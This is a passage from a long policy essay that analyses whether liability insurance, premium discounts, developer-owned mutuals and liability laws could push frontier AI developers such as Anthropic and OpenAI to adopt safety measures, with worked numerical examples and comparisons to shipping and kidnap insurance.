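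Trout estimates that the most cover any company can get is about $20 billion, by combining several policies. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to back every policy they sold, including those on houses and cars. Anthropic alone was worth around $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nick Studer of Marsh told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Hindustan Times republished, that insurers have too little capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom is creating, though he thinks this is changing.

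The largest technology companies can also insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Suppose a corporate group pays its captive $30 million for a $300 million policy. The group keeps the $30 million, less running costs, if there are no claims, but it would have to pay all of a $300 million claim itself. A 25 percent safety discount on the premium would only move $7.5 million from one of the group's accounts to another.

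A captive insurer can still show managers what their risks cost. If it buys reinsurance, the reinsurer can also ask questions and set conditions. Companies seldom publish what their captives cover, so it's hard to tell how much AI risk Microsoft, Alphabet and similar firms already insure through them. Trout would bar pure captives, which insure only their owner, from any compulsory scheme.

### How much would a discount save?

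Trout assumes an average premium rate of 2 to 3 percent across all American property and casualty insurance. The cyber policy that Travelers sold ICS had a rate of 2.2 percent, while nuclear liability cover costs only about 0.2 percent. A frontier developer would probably pay more than the average, because underwriters charge extra for risks they can't measure. The table uses rates of 3 percent and, as a made-up high case, 10 percent. It applies an assumed 25 percent discount for meeting a safety standard, which is slightly more than car insurers often gave for LoJack.

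The last column compares the savings with Anthropic's revenue. The company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from its amended prospectus reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $7.7 million an hour.

| Limit | Premium rate | Premium | Saving from a 25% discount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it in revenue |
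|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 3% | $9 million | $2.25 million | 18 minutes |
| $300 million | 10% | $30 million | $7.5 million | 59 minutes |
| $2 billion | 3% | $60 million | $15 million | 2 hours |
| $2 billion | 10% | $200 million | $50 million | 6.5 hours |
| $20 billion | 3% | $600 million | $150 million | 20 hours |
| $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion | $500 million | 2.7 days |

Comparing a saving with revenue understates it, because every dollar off a premium adds a dollar of profit, while most revenue goes on costs. thezvi cites an operating margin of 11 percent for the quarter, adjusted to exclude some expenses. On its official accounts, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. At the adjusted margin, the company would need about nine hours of business, not one, to earn $7.5 million in profit. A saving of that size still isn't enough to change how it trains a model.

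### What would a delay cost?

Some safety measures cost much less than the $7.5 million discount on a $300 million policy. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, so the discount would cover the credits for 18 such investigations. Trying to open a website from inside a sandbox, to check that the sandbox is sealed, costs almost nothing. But if a company with Anthropic's money hasn't done a cheap check, it has probably overlooked it, and an underwriter would help more by asking about the check than by offering a discount for it.

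Developers tend to resist measures that slow them down. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $54 million a day, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. If a safety standard required a two-week pause in training that left a tenth of this capacity idle, Anthropic would waste about $76 million, about ten times the $7.5 million discount. It could reduce the waste by using the idle chips to serve customers.

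Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all of it is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The $7.5 million would pay for less than two hours of that computing.

A late release can cost more than idle chips. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5 percent, a made-up figure, and extra testing delays it by two weeks. The company would lose about $129 million in sales. It would save little on computing, because it must pay for much of its capacity "regardless of actual usage". A $7.5 million discount would offset about 20 hours of the delay, and the $50 million discount on a $2 billion policy would offset a little over five days.

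With a $20 billion policy at a 10 percent rate, the discount would make up for nearly eight weeks. So price could influence even Anthropic if the policy were large enough and the rate high enough. But Anthropic would have to pay premiums of $2 billion a year before the discount, and nobody is offering it that policy.

These sums leave out the customers a developer could permanently lose if a rival releases its model during the delay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If that's right, to get Anthropic to slow down alone, an insurer would have to compensate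 it for the risk of falling behind, which could cost many billions.

### Most of a catastrophe falls outside the policy

Coverage limits, as well as small premiums, keep discounts small. A fair discount can't exceed what the insurer expects to save, and the insurer saves nothing on the part of a loss above its limit.

Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the developer would be legally liable for the full loss. The measure prevents $100 million of expected harm a year (0.5 percent of $20 billion), but an insurer with a $300 million policy limit saves only $1.5 million a year (0.5 percent of $300 million). In general, the insurer's expected saving is the fall in the chance of a loss multiplied by the loss or the limit, whichever is smaller.

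| Size of the loss | Expected harm prevented per year | Part that a $300 million policy covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 100% |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $1.5 million | 15% |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $1.5 million | 1.5% |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 million | 0.15% |

This measure alone does not justify even the 25 percent discount. At a 10 percent rate, the premium is $30 million, so a saving of $1.5 million justifies a 5 percent discount. The insurer could offer more only if the measure also prevented smaller claims.

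By the same arithmetic, insurance creates little moral hazard here. An uninsured developer with enough money to pay for the disaster gains $100 million a year from the measure. If it buys a $300 million policy at a price that ignores safety, it still gains $98.5 million. If the insurer prices the risk correctly, the gain returns to $100 million. The policy barely changes how careful the developer should be about a $20 billion disaster, so a policy of this size is unlikely to make frontier developers much more reckless or much safer.

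The policy covers all of a $300 million loss except the deductible, so the developer's financial reason to prevent such a loss depends almost entirely on whether the premium reflects safety. Insurers therefore have the most influence over accidents that seriously harm victims but that the developer can easily absorb.

In practice the policy may cover less than $1.5 million of the benefit. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which rules out coverage for many of the worst scenarios. Policies also usually have a per-claim limit far below the yearly limit. If OpenAI's $300 million were the yearly limit, its policy might pay much less for a single disaster.

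### When is a developer judgment-proof?

So far, the developer in the example could pay the whole $20 billion. If it had only $5 billion, the measure would save it $25 million a year instead of $100 million, because it can't lose more than it has. It would then turn down a $50 million safeguard that was well worth the cost to everyone else.

Trout tested which AI companies are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, by asking whether each could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but most start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI, because their investors might have provided the money or might have left. He concluded that other problems, such as the race for market share, do more to make large developers careless than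 an inability to pay does.

His figures are from 2025 and Anthropic has grown enormously since.

| | Trout's 2025 figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at a yearly rate | about $2 billion | about $68 billion |
| Valuation | about $60 billion | about $1.5 trillion |

On 30 September 2026 Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a bill of $20 billion, Trout's figure, would have taken about 15 percent of it. The share sale and a private placement in November then raised $107.3 billion, nearly all for the company and the rest for its founders. Anthropic is clearly no longer judgment-proof against a $20 billion bill.

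Anthropic could still be judgment-proof in a larger disaster. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. After a catastrophe, customers might leave while those payments were still due, and victims would compete with suppliers for whatever was left. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation wouldn't help much, because its shares would fall just when it needed to sell them.

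Suppose Anthropic could raise $200 billion in an emergency, and a safety measure halves a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. The measure prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year but saves the company only $1 billion, because it could pay only $200 billion of the loss. Expected claims on a $20 billion policy, the largest Trout thinks anyone could buy, would fall by only $100 million a year. Trout also expects insurers to do little about judgment-proofness (the inability to pay full damages) at the biggest developers, because any policy would be small compared with those companies' own assets.

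OpenAI's position is harder to judge. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, citing accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The revenue matches the projection Trout used, but the loss is well above the $14 billion that one of his sources thought OpenAI might lose in 2026. Since OpenAI survived that loss, it could probably survive the $20 billion bill in Trout's test if investors still believed in it, though they might not after the accident that caused the bill.

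If large developers take too little care even though they can pay for most accidents, more coverage won't fix the problem. Trout points to research on managers, who often hold a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so they have little reason to spend money preventing a disaster that probably won't happen during their tenure. A premium helps by making the company pay for part of that risk this year. But $30 million a year is about 0.15 percent of what Anthropic spends on computing at its current rate, and few managers would notice it.

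### Do developers need the scarce cover?

If George Lewin-Smith of Testudo is right that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover, an insurer could offer its limited capacity to whichever developer accepted the strictest audit. Rationing cover this way seems more promising than varying its price, since a developer can't get around a shortage by paying more.

How much a developer would do to get that cover depends on how much it would lose without it. Suppose Anthropic could buy a $2 billion policy at a 3 percent rate, and the insurer expects to pay out half the premium in claims. Anthropic would pay $60 million a year and get back an average of $30 million. Without the policy, it would be $30 million a year better off on average but would occasionally face a $2 billion loss, about 1.5 percent of the cash it held in September. A company with that much cash might buy the policy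 for peace of mind, but it wouldn't hand over its most sensitive records to get it unless someone else required it to have the cover.

Trout says general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses, so a developer that lost both might lose contracts worth far more than any premium discount. This gives insurers little influence over AI safety now, because general liability insurers mostly don't assess AI risk and a developer can choose among many of them. Insurers would have more influence if large customers also started asking for affirmative AI cover. A bank that uses an AI agent to move money might reasonably ask for it, particularly since developers' standard terms leave the bank with most of any loss.

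Developers' promises to customers can also increase their need for insurance. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no limit. These could leave the company owing more than a capped policy would pay.

### Do investors care?

The Journal reports that insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure investors and regulators. A policy can reassure them even if its limit is far below the possible loss, because it suggests that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to bear some of it.

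An insurer's approval could be worth much more than a discount. If it raised Anthropic's value by 0.1 percent, shareholders would gain $1.5 billion, 200 times the $7.5 million saving.

Anthropic's share sale is a reason to doubt that investors demand much insurance. The company told them that the entire industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and they still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first sought. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. We can't know what investors would have paid if Anthropic had been fully insured, but the lack of cover didn't deter them. They also can't easily force the company to buy more insurance, because its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote.

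Lenders may have more influence, because they can write insurance requirements into a loan and don't share in the profits if a gamble pays off. thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. If better coverage cut the interest rate on $10 billion of debt by a tenth of a percentage point, the company would save $10 million a year, more than the discount on a $300 million policy.

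A small policy shouldn't reassure anyone very much. An insurer that charges $5 million for a $50 million limit breaks even, before expenses, if the chance of a full claim is 10 percent a year. Its willingness to sell suggests it thinks the chance is lower than that. But the sale doesn't help an investor tell whether the yearly risk of a disaster is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

### Would executives fear losing their own cover?

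Directors' and officers' insurance covers shareholder lawsuits against the people who decide whether to release a model. A threat to that coverage could influence an executive when saving the company a few million dollars in premiums wouldn't.

In an October 2026 social media post, David Sacks suggested that an insurer might deny this cover over a safety problem that staff had reported. An internal report wouldn't normally cancel a policy by itself. The insurer would need grounds in the contract, such as a false answer on the application or an exclusion for problems that managers already knew about. An executive who received the report and acted on it would have a good defense against either. The threat therefore works best against roughly the right people, executives who hid the report from their insurer or did nothing about it.

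If the insurer refuses to pay a claim against a developer's directors, a solvent developer usually reimburses them and bears the cost itself. The directors may have to pay personally in two cases. The first is a suit that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, because Delaware law, which applies to Anthropic, generally doesn't let a company reimburse directors for what they pay to settle one. The second is bankruptcy, when the company has no money to reimburse anyone. Both are quite likely after a catastrophe, so for the largest risks, directors' cover seems a stronger incentive than a discount.

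Since 2022, Delaware has let companies insure their own directors through captives, which are insurers the companies own. This would weaken an outside insurer's threat to withdraw as long as the company stayed solvent. Directors' liability insurers have also rarely set safety conditions, and an insurer that denied a claim could hurt the shareholders whose settlement it would have funded.

Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. Companies that have just gone public can expect this because they have many more shareholders who might sue. Hunton warns that these policies may also contain ordinary exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, that an insurer could use to contest an AI claim. Executives who can't tell whether an AI accident is covered have some reason to fear accidents in general, but no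 particular reason to adopt one safeguard over another. An insurer could give them a reason to adopt a specific safeguard by agreeing to delete an exclusion once the developer shows that serious safety reports reach the board.

### What does a refusal tell outsiders?

If an insurer examined a developer and refused to cover it, customers, investors and regulators might take that as a warning. The developer might improve its safety practices to avoid the embarrassment, even if it didn't need the money.

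An insurer's refusal to cover a developer is a stronger warning of carelessness when insurers rarely refuse careful developers. Suppose half of all developers are careless and insurers refuse 90 percent of them. If insurers also refuse 80 percent of careful developers, a refusal raises the chance that a developer is careless from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If they refuse just 10 percent of careful developers, it raises the chance to 90 percent.

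The current market looks more like the first case. The Decoder reports that insurers declined to offer comprehensive AI cover to OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they feared huge jury awards. Insurers also worry about correlated losses and lack the capital for very large limits. All of these reasons would lead an insurer to turn down even a very careful developer. Outsiders seldom hear about refusals because neither the applicant nor its broker has a reason to announce them.

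An insurer's refusal to cover a developer would be more informative if insurers published a standard, covered some frontier developers that met it and turned away others that didn't. Outsiders could then compare similar companies.

### Smaller developers

A discount matters more to a smaller company. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue, about what Trout reports for the Canadian company Cohere in 2025, would pay $5 million for a $50 million policy at a 10 percent rate. A 25 percent discount would save it $1.25 million, which could pay for several safety engineers. That saving is 1.25 percent of its revenue, more than 100 times the share of revenue that the $7.5 million saving would be for Anthropic. Smaller developers also have less cash to cover an ordinary lawsuit and less name recognition to win over doubtful customers, so they have more reason to accept an audit in return for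 coverage.

They are also much more likely to be judgment-proof. Trout found that most of their value lay in software, brands and skilled staff. Victims couldn't collect much of that in a bankruptcy, particularly in California, where an employer can't stop its engineers from leaving for a competitor. A company that investors value at $6 billion might have far less than that to pay them.

He discussed Elon Musk's xAI among the start-ups but counted it as a special case because it had the direct backing of the world's richest man and controlled a huge supercomputer, Colossus. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since outgrown that group and stands to receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic alone.

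Suppose a small developer has $500 million in assets that victims could collect, and a $10 million safeguard would halve the 1 percent yearly chance that its model causes a $20 billion loss. The safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm but save the developer only $2.5 million, so the developer won't buy it. A $50 million insurance policy priced by risk would add $250,000 to that saving. With a $2 billion policy, the safeguard would take $10 million off the premium, bringing the developer's total saving to $12.5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

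Trout therefore expects insurance to do more about judgment-proofness at smaller developers than at large ones. But this developer would buy the $2 billion policy only if a law, a lender or a large customer required it. The premium would be at least $20 million a year just to cover expected claims, and in a $20 billion disaster the insurer would pay the victims $2 billion and the developer would still go bankrupt.

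## Would members-only insurance persuade reluctant developers to join a safety agreement?

Frontier developers can't buy multibillion-dollar AI cover from ordinary insurers, but they could insure one another. They would form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, and admit only developers that pass an audit against an agreed safety standard. A reluctant developer would have to adopt the standard to get the cover. Trout and colleagues think such a mutual could also fund safety research that would help every developer but that none wants to pay for alone.

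### From admission to expulsion

Suppose five developers set up a mutual that covers each of them for up to $2 billion after an AI catastrophe. Applicants have to pass an audit before they can join. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes roughly this kind of audit, in which outside experts with "deep, secure access to non-public information" check a developer's safety claims and practices against the relevant standards. The mutual should choose the auditor itself, because its members will pay if the auditor misses something.

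Inspectors return regularly once a member has been admitted, and again after any big change, and their findings affect the member's premium. A mutual can charge less than an ordinary insurer because it has no outside shareholders and returns any surplus to its members. After talking to insurers, Trout expected them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and to be unwilling to sell much more than $500 million of it.

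In this made-up example, each of the five members pays $30 million a year, of which $10 million covers running costs. After five years without a claim, the mutual has $500 million. If one member then causes a $2 billion loss, the mutual is $1.5 billion short and has to demand the rest from its members, which is known as a call. Split equally, the call comes to $300 million each, or $375 million if the developer that caused the loss is bankrupt. Trout and colleagues want outside insurers and reinsurers to share the risk but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

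A call that large would tempt members to resign, so the rules would have to keep them liable for accidents that happened while they belonged. If expulsion could cancel a member's cover for past accidents, victims might go unpaid. It would be safer to end cover only for future accidents, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem. Even then, members might hesitate to expel a large developer, because they would lose its premiums and its share of future calls.

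### Trout's mutual and Friedman's

Trout's mutual would insure only the few leading developers, against catastrophes that other policies exclude. He expects it to have no competitors in this market if the law requires developers to carry insurance.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), written while Friedman was a law student, proposes a law that would make the rest of the industry pay any damages a developer can't pay after a catastrophe. A formula based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue would set each company's share. Developers could then choose to form mutuals to protect themselves from this cost. Members that met minimum safety standards would get basic cover, and those that took further precautions would get more. Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals, although they compete with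 each other and could buy insurance elsewhere.

Trout's mutual would pay claims up to the policy limit, while Friedman's shared liability would, in its simplest form, apply only once the developer that caused the disaster had run out of money.

If a mutual isn't backed by a law, a developer that stays out avoids paying for the members' accidents. Under Friedman's law, it would owe a share of everyone's catastrophes whether or not it joined a mutual, so it would save less by staying out. However, two developers with the same computing power, model size and revenue would owe about the same under his formula, even if one was much more careful. Friedman also accepts that the law would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

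### Which developers would join?

Without a law to compel it, a developer gains from joining if:

premium saving + value of cover unavailable elsewhere + commercial benefit of membership > cost of compliance + share of others' losses

The table applies this to three imaginary companies, using illustrative figures in millions of dollars a year. The premium saving is what an outside insurer would charge for the company's own risk, minus what the mutual would charge. The share of others' losses is what the company pays towards other members' accidents, minus what they pay towards its own.

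| | Cautious developer | Self-insuring technology giant | Small newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium saving | +10 | 0 | +2 |
| Cover unavailable elsewhere | +15 | +2 | +3 |
| Commercial benefit | +40 | +10 | +20 |
| Cost of compliance | −30 | −150 | −20 |
| Share of others' losses | −15 | −20 | +5 |
| Total | +20 | −158 | +10 |

The cautious developer joins because it already does most of what the standard requires. For the same reason, joining barely changes how it behaves.

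The giant stays out because it can pay large claims itself and because complying would, among other things, delay a major release by two weeks. According to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report, Microsoft, Meta and Google have already used captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover) for internet-era liabilities, and OpenAI had discussed setting one up.

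The newcomer changes its behavior most. It spends $20 million on safeguards that it would otherwise have skipped, because customers who have never heard of it trust the membership. It also gains the amount shown in the last row, because the mutual has underestimated the newcomer's risk and the other members pay part of its expected claims. But if compliance cost $35 million instead of $20 million, the newcomer would lose $5 million a year by joining. A standard that large developers wrote for themselves could easily make joining unprofitable for the newcomer.

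Large customers could change the giant's decision by refusing to buy from non-members. If the giant would otherwise lose $800 million in sales at a 25 percent profit margin, the commercial benefit of joining would rise from $10 million to $200 million, for a net gain of $32 million a year. But customers can't make that demand while only one or two suppliers belong, so the first members would benefit much less than later ones.

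Large technology companies join safety bodies that require little of them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Musk's xAI. Members fund safety research and share some information, which is far easier to accept than a strict audit and a possible bill for $300 million.

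### Easier terms elsewhere

A developer outside the agreement may not need the mutual if another insurer will cover it with fewer questions. Suppose an ordinary insurer offers the developer a $50 million policy after a short questionnaire. Many customers would see little difference between that insurer's certificate and the mutual's, so the developer would keep $15 million of the $20 million commercial benefit and avoid the whole cost of compliance. That is more than the $10 million it would gain from the mutual.

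Such offers are quite likely for small policies. Trout expects insurers in a new market to underprice, partly to win customers and partly to collect claims data before their rivals do. Insurers are much less likely to underprice a $2 billion policy, because a single claim could ruin them. The mutual therefore has the most control over developers that want very large limits, and the least over those that only need a certificate to show a customer.

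Developers outside the agreement could turn to catastrophe bonds, which pass disaster losses to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) presents these bonds as a way to make developers adopt tougher safety standards, but that depends on investors insisting on the standards. Trout and colleagues note that investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and someone would still have to assess the developer.

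Competition also discourages insurers from paying to make customers safer, because a rival can then offer those customers a lower premium without having paid for the work. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance to show that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. Those monopolies were public, so the finding may not apply to an insurer owned by AI companies.

A monopoly insurer also has a reason to keep standards low. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry. If the mutual raised the normal level of care, any member that fell short would be easier to sue. Trout therefore expects a monopoly insurer to bring laggards up to the existing standard but not necessarily to raise it. He prefers strict liability, partly because companies could not then use low industry standards as a defence.

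### When the riskiest developers are the keenest

A mutual that charges everyone the same premium may attract careless developers and lose careful ones, who would be paying for the careless members' claims. Insurers call this adverse selection. Suppose four developers want $2 billion of cover, each will pay up to 40 percent more than its own expected claims, and the mutual has no running costs.

| Developer | Yearly chance of a $2 billion claim | Expected claims per year | Most it would pay |
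|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | $10 million | $14 million |
| B | 1% | $20 million | $28 million |
| C | 1.5% | $30 million | $42 million |
| D | 3% | $60 million | $84 million |

If all four developers join, the mutual must charge each one $30 million. A and B leave because they refuse to pay that much. The premium then rises to $45 million to cover C and D, so C leaves too, and the mutual insures only D, the most dangerous developer.

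Risk-based premiums can prevent this. If each developer pays a premium equal to its own expected claims, from $10 million for A to $60 million for D, all four stay. The mutual can divide calls in the same proportions. On a $1.5 billion call, A would then owe $125 million instead of $375 million, and D would owe $750 million.

The mutual needs inspections to set those premiums, and a developer's willingness to be inspected may itself indicate how risky it is to insure. Trout cites a study of American drivers in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount. Monitoring then made them 30 percent safer still. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, recommends tying cover to monitoring and disclosure, and having the policyholder bear part of each loss.

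A driver's monitor counts hard braking, but nobody has an equally simple measure for a frontier developer. If inspectors mistook A for C, they would charge it $30 million and A would leave. Members would benefit if a strong competitor got a bad rating, so they might also pressure the inspectors. An independent board could reduce that pressure, but it couldn't make the ratings more accurate.

Accurate premiums can also drive away the developer that the others most want to include. The example assumes that D knows how dangerous it is. Trout thinks overconfident people buy too little insurance, and that the company racing fastest to build powerful AI is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. If D believed its risk was as low as A's, it would pay at most $14 million, so it would reject a $60 million quote.

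The mutual could charge D less to persuade it to join, but the careful members would have to make up the difference. Friedman's tiers are a better compromise. D could start with limited cover in return for basic safeguards, and the other members would risk less money on it while inspectors got to know the company.

### Why shipowners stay in their clubs

Shipowners have run mutuals of this kind since the 1850s. Their protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs cover claims for injured crew, lost cargo, oil spills and other harm to others. The twelve clubs in the International Group insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above a certain size, buy reinsurance together and can ask members for extra money after a bad year.

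A ship normally has to be "in class" to get cover. This means a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships, has surveyed the hull and machinery and found them acceptable. If the ship loses its class, it generally loses its insurance. The clubs also send their own surveyors, particularly to older ships.

An uninsured ship has trouble earning money, mainly because of port rules. A 1969 oil pollution treaty requires tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to have proof of insurance, and participating countries must enforce this at their ports. European Union law requires most commercial ships entering EU ports to have liability insurance. Banks and cargo owners often ask for it too. A shipowner who thinks the club's standards are excessive still has to meet them or find another insurer that the ports will accept.

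The clubs' agreement also limits how far one club can undercut another to win a ship's business, so they have less reason to relax their standards. European competition authorities have examined the agreement several times and allowed it to continue, with some changes.

Even so, ships can operate outside the system when enough ports allow it. Since 2022 a large "shadow fleet" of tankers, many of them old, has carried Russian oil without insurance from the International Group. Sanctions rather than safety standards pushed these ships out, but they kept sailing because some ports accepted other insurers or didn't check their papers carefully.

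Frontier developers face no equivalent of a port that turns away uninsured ships. The nearest thing is probably a cloud company that rents out computing power, since developers can't train or run large models without chips. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the largest cloud companies, also develop AI. They would be deciding whether their competitors could operate, and they would be unlikely to deny computing power to their own AI projects. A developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download also needs much less from a cloud company after training.

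### What keeps kidnap insurers in line?

Kidnap insurance reimburses a family or company that pays a ransom. It could easily make kidnapping more common, because criminals may expect more money from an insured victim. A generous insurer also hurts other insurers, because if its customers pay $5 million within a week, kidnappers will ask the next family for at least as much.

A small group of insurers, centred on Lloyd's of London, has kept this under some control. A policy usually comes with a specialist negotiator, who bargains patiently so that the kidnappers don't conclude there is plenty more money. Customers normally have to keep the policy secret and raise the ransom themselves before claiming it back. Trout cites Anja Shortland, a political economist who studied the Lloyd's market in 2017, for the view that having so few insurers was critical to this control.

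No port authority enforces these practices, but exclusion is harmful because insurers and their customers depend on the same small circle of people. A customer without a policy may have to negotiate without expert help. An insurer that regularly overpaid would risk losing the cooperation of reinsurers and colleagues, and its future claims would rise.

Trout also reports anecdotal evidence that banning kidnap insurance may have reduced kidnapping, so the insurers may be limiting a problem that their product makes worse.

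A few AI insurers could copy this discipline more easily than the shipping rules because it doesn't need a treaty, but they would have a less immediate reason to enforce it. An overpaid ransom can push up the next demand within months, so other insurers soon notice. An insurer that covers a careless AI developer may collect premiums for years before anything goes wrong, while its stricter competitors lose customers.

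### When is a joint refusal a boycott?

In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from most federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover agreements to boycott, coerce or intimidate. If several insurers agreed to refuse a developer all cover until it signed a safety agreement, they could be breaking the law, though each insurer can still turn the developer down on its own.

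In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished between jointly insisting on certain terms in an insurance policy and boycotting someone by withholding other business until they accept those terms. By that reasoning, insurers might be able to agree on an audit requirement for AI catastrophe policies. Refusing to insure a developer's office buildings until it passed the audit would look much more like a boycott.

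A mutual owned by AI developers could face antitrust lawsuits, because its owners compete with the companies it turns away. The antitrust exemption for insurance may not protect an agreement among developers about how to build their products. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative doesn't automatically break antitrust law by expelling a member. The legal risk is greater if the cooperative has market power or controls something its competitors need. Members-only insurance attracts reluctant developers only if they need it, so the mutual would be most vulnerable to a lawsuit when developers had the strongest reason to join.

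Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine cooperation on safety, but he suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the law to remove any doubt. Without one, developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states its view of a proposed arrangement. ProMarket recommends this for AI companies that work together on cyber defence, to keep such a group from becoming a cover for an illegal cartel. A mutual would have a better case if it published its standard, used independent auditors and admitted any developer that passed, including one its members would rather not compete with.

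## Should the law require frontier developers to buy insurance?

Liability insurance pays only what a policyholder legally owes, so a law requiring frontier developers to buy it would do little good if they were rarely liable for the harm their models cause.

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, and the law makes it buy a $2 billion policy. If courts would always make the developer pay, the insurer expects to lose $20 million a year, and a safety measure that halves the risk saves the insurer $10 million. If victims would win only one case in ten, the same measure saves it $1 million, so the insurer can justify only a tenth of the discount even though the disaster is just as likely.

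In their Institute for Law & AI comments to California's working group, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold point out that even if insurance is compulsory, premiums stop tracking risk wherever companies escape liability, whether through gaps in the law, special protections, weak enforcement or a federal law that overrides state law.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But American courts have set few precedents on whether the developer or the company using an agent pays when it goes wrong, or on how careful either has to be. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely shielded earlier internet companies from lawsuits over content on their platforms. It may not protect AI companies as much, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited by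 Hindustan Times, because their models help create the content.

### Strict liability or a shield?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, summarises its model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and developers couldn't shift liability to them by contract.

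OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would do nearly the opposite for disasters of about the same size. SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from civil liability when their models contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A developer could meet the bill's safety requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's, or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Compulsory insurance for such disasters would hardly ever pay out under the bill, so insurers would have little reason to prevent them.

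Trout prefers strict liability partly because an insurer then has to prevent accidents to cut its losses, whereas under a negligence rule it can hire good lawyers instead. But the Future of Life Institute's summary doesn't include a duty to insure, so a small developer could still owe far more than it can pay.

### Charging for a disaster nobody could pay for

Even strict liability can't make a developer pay in full for damage that would bankrupt any developer and its insurers, or that would leave no court to hear the case. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay earlier. If a model causes a smaller accident that shows it could have caused an uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

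Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million. A developer that could pay at most $200 billion stands to lose only $2 million on average, so a safeguard that halves the risk saves it $1 million. Suppose the model also has a 5 percent chance of causing a related accident that does $20 million of damage. Simplified to one possible accident, Weil's rule gives:

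punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident

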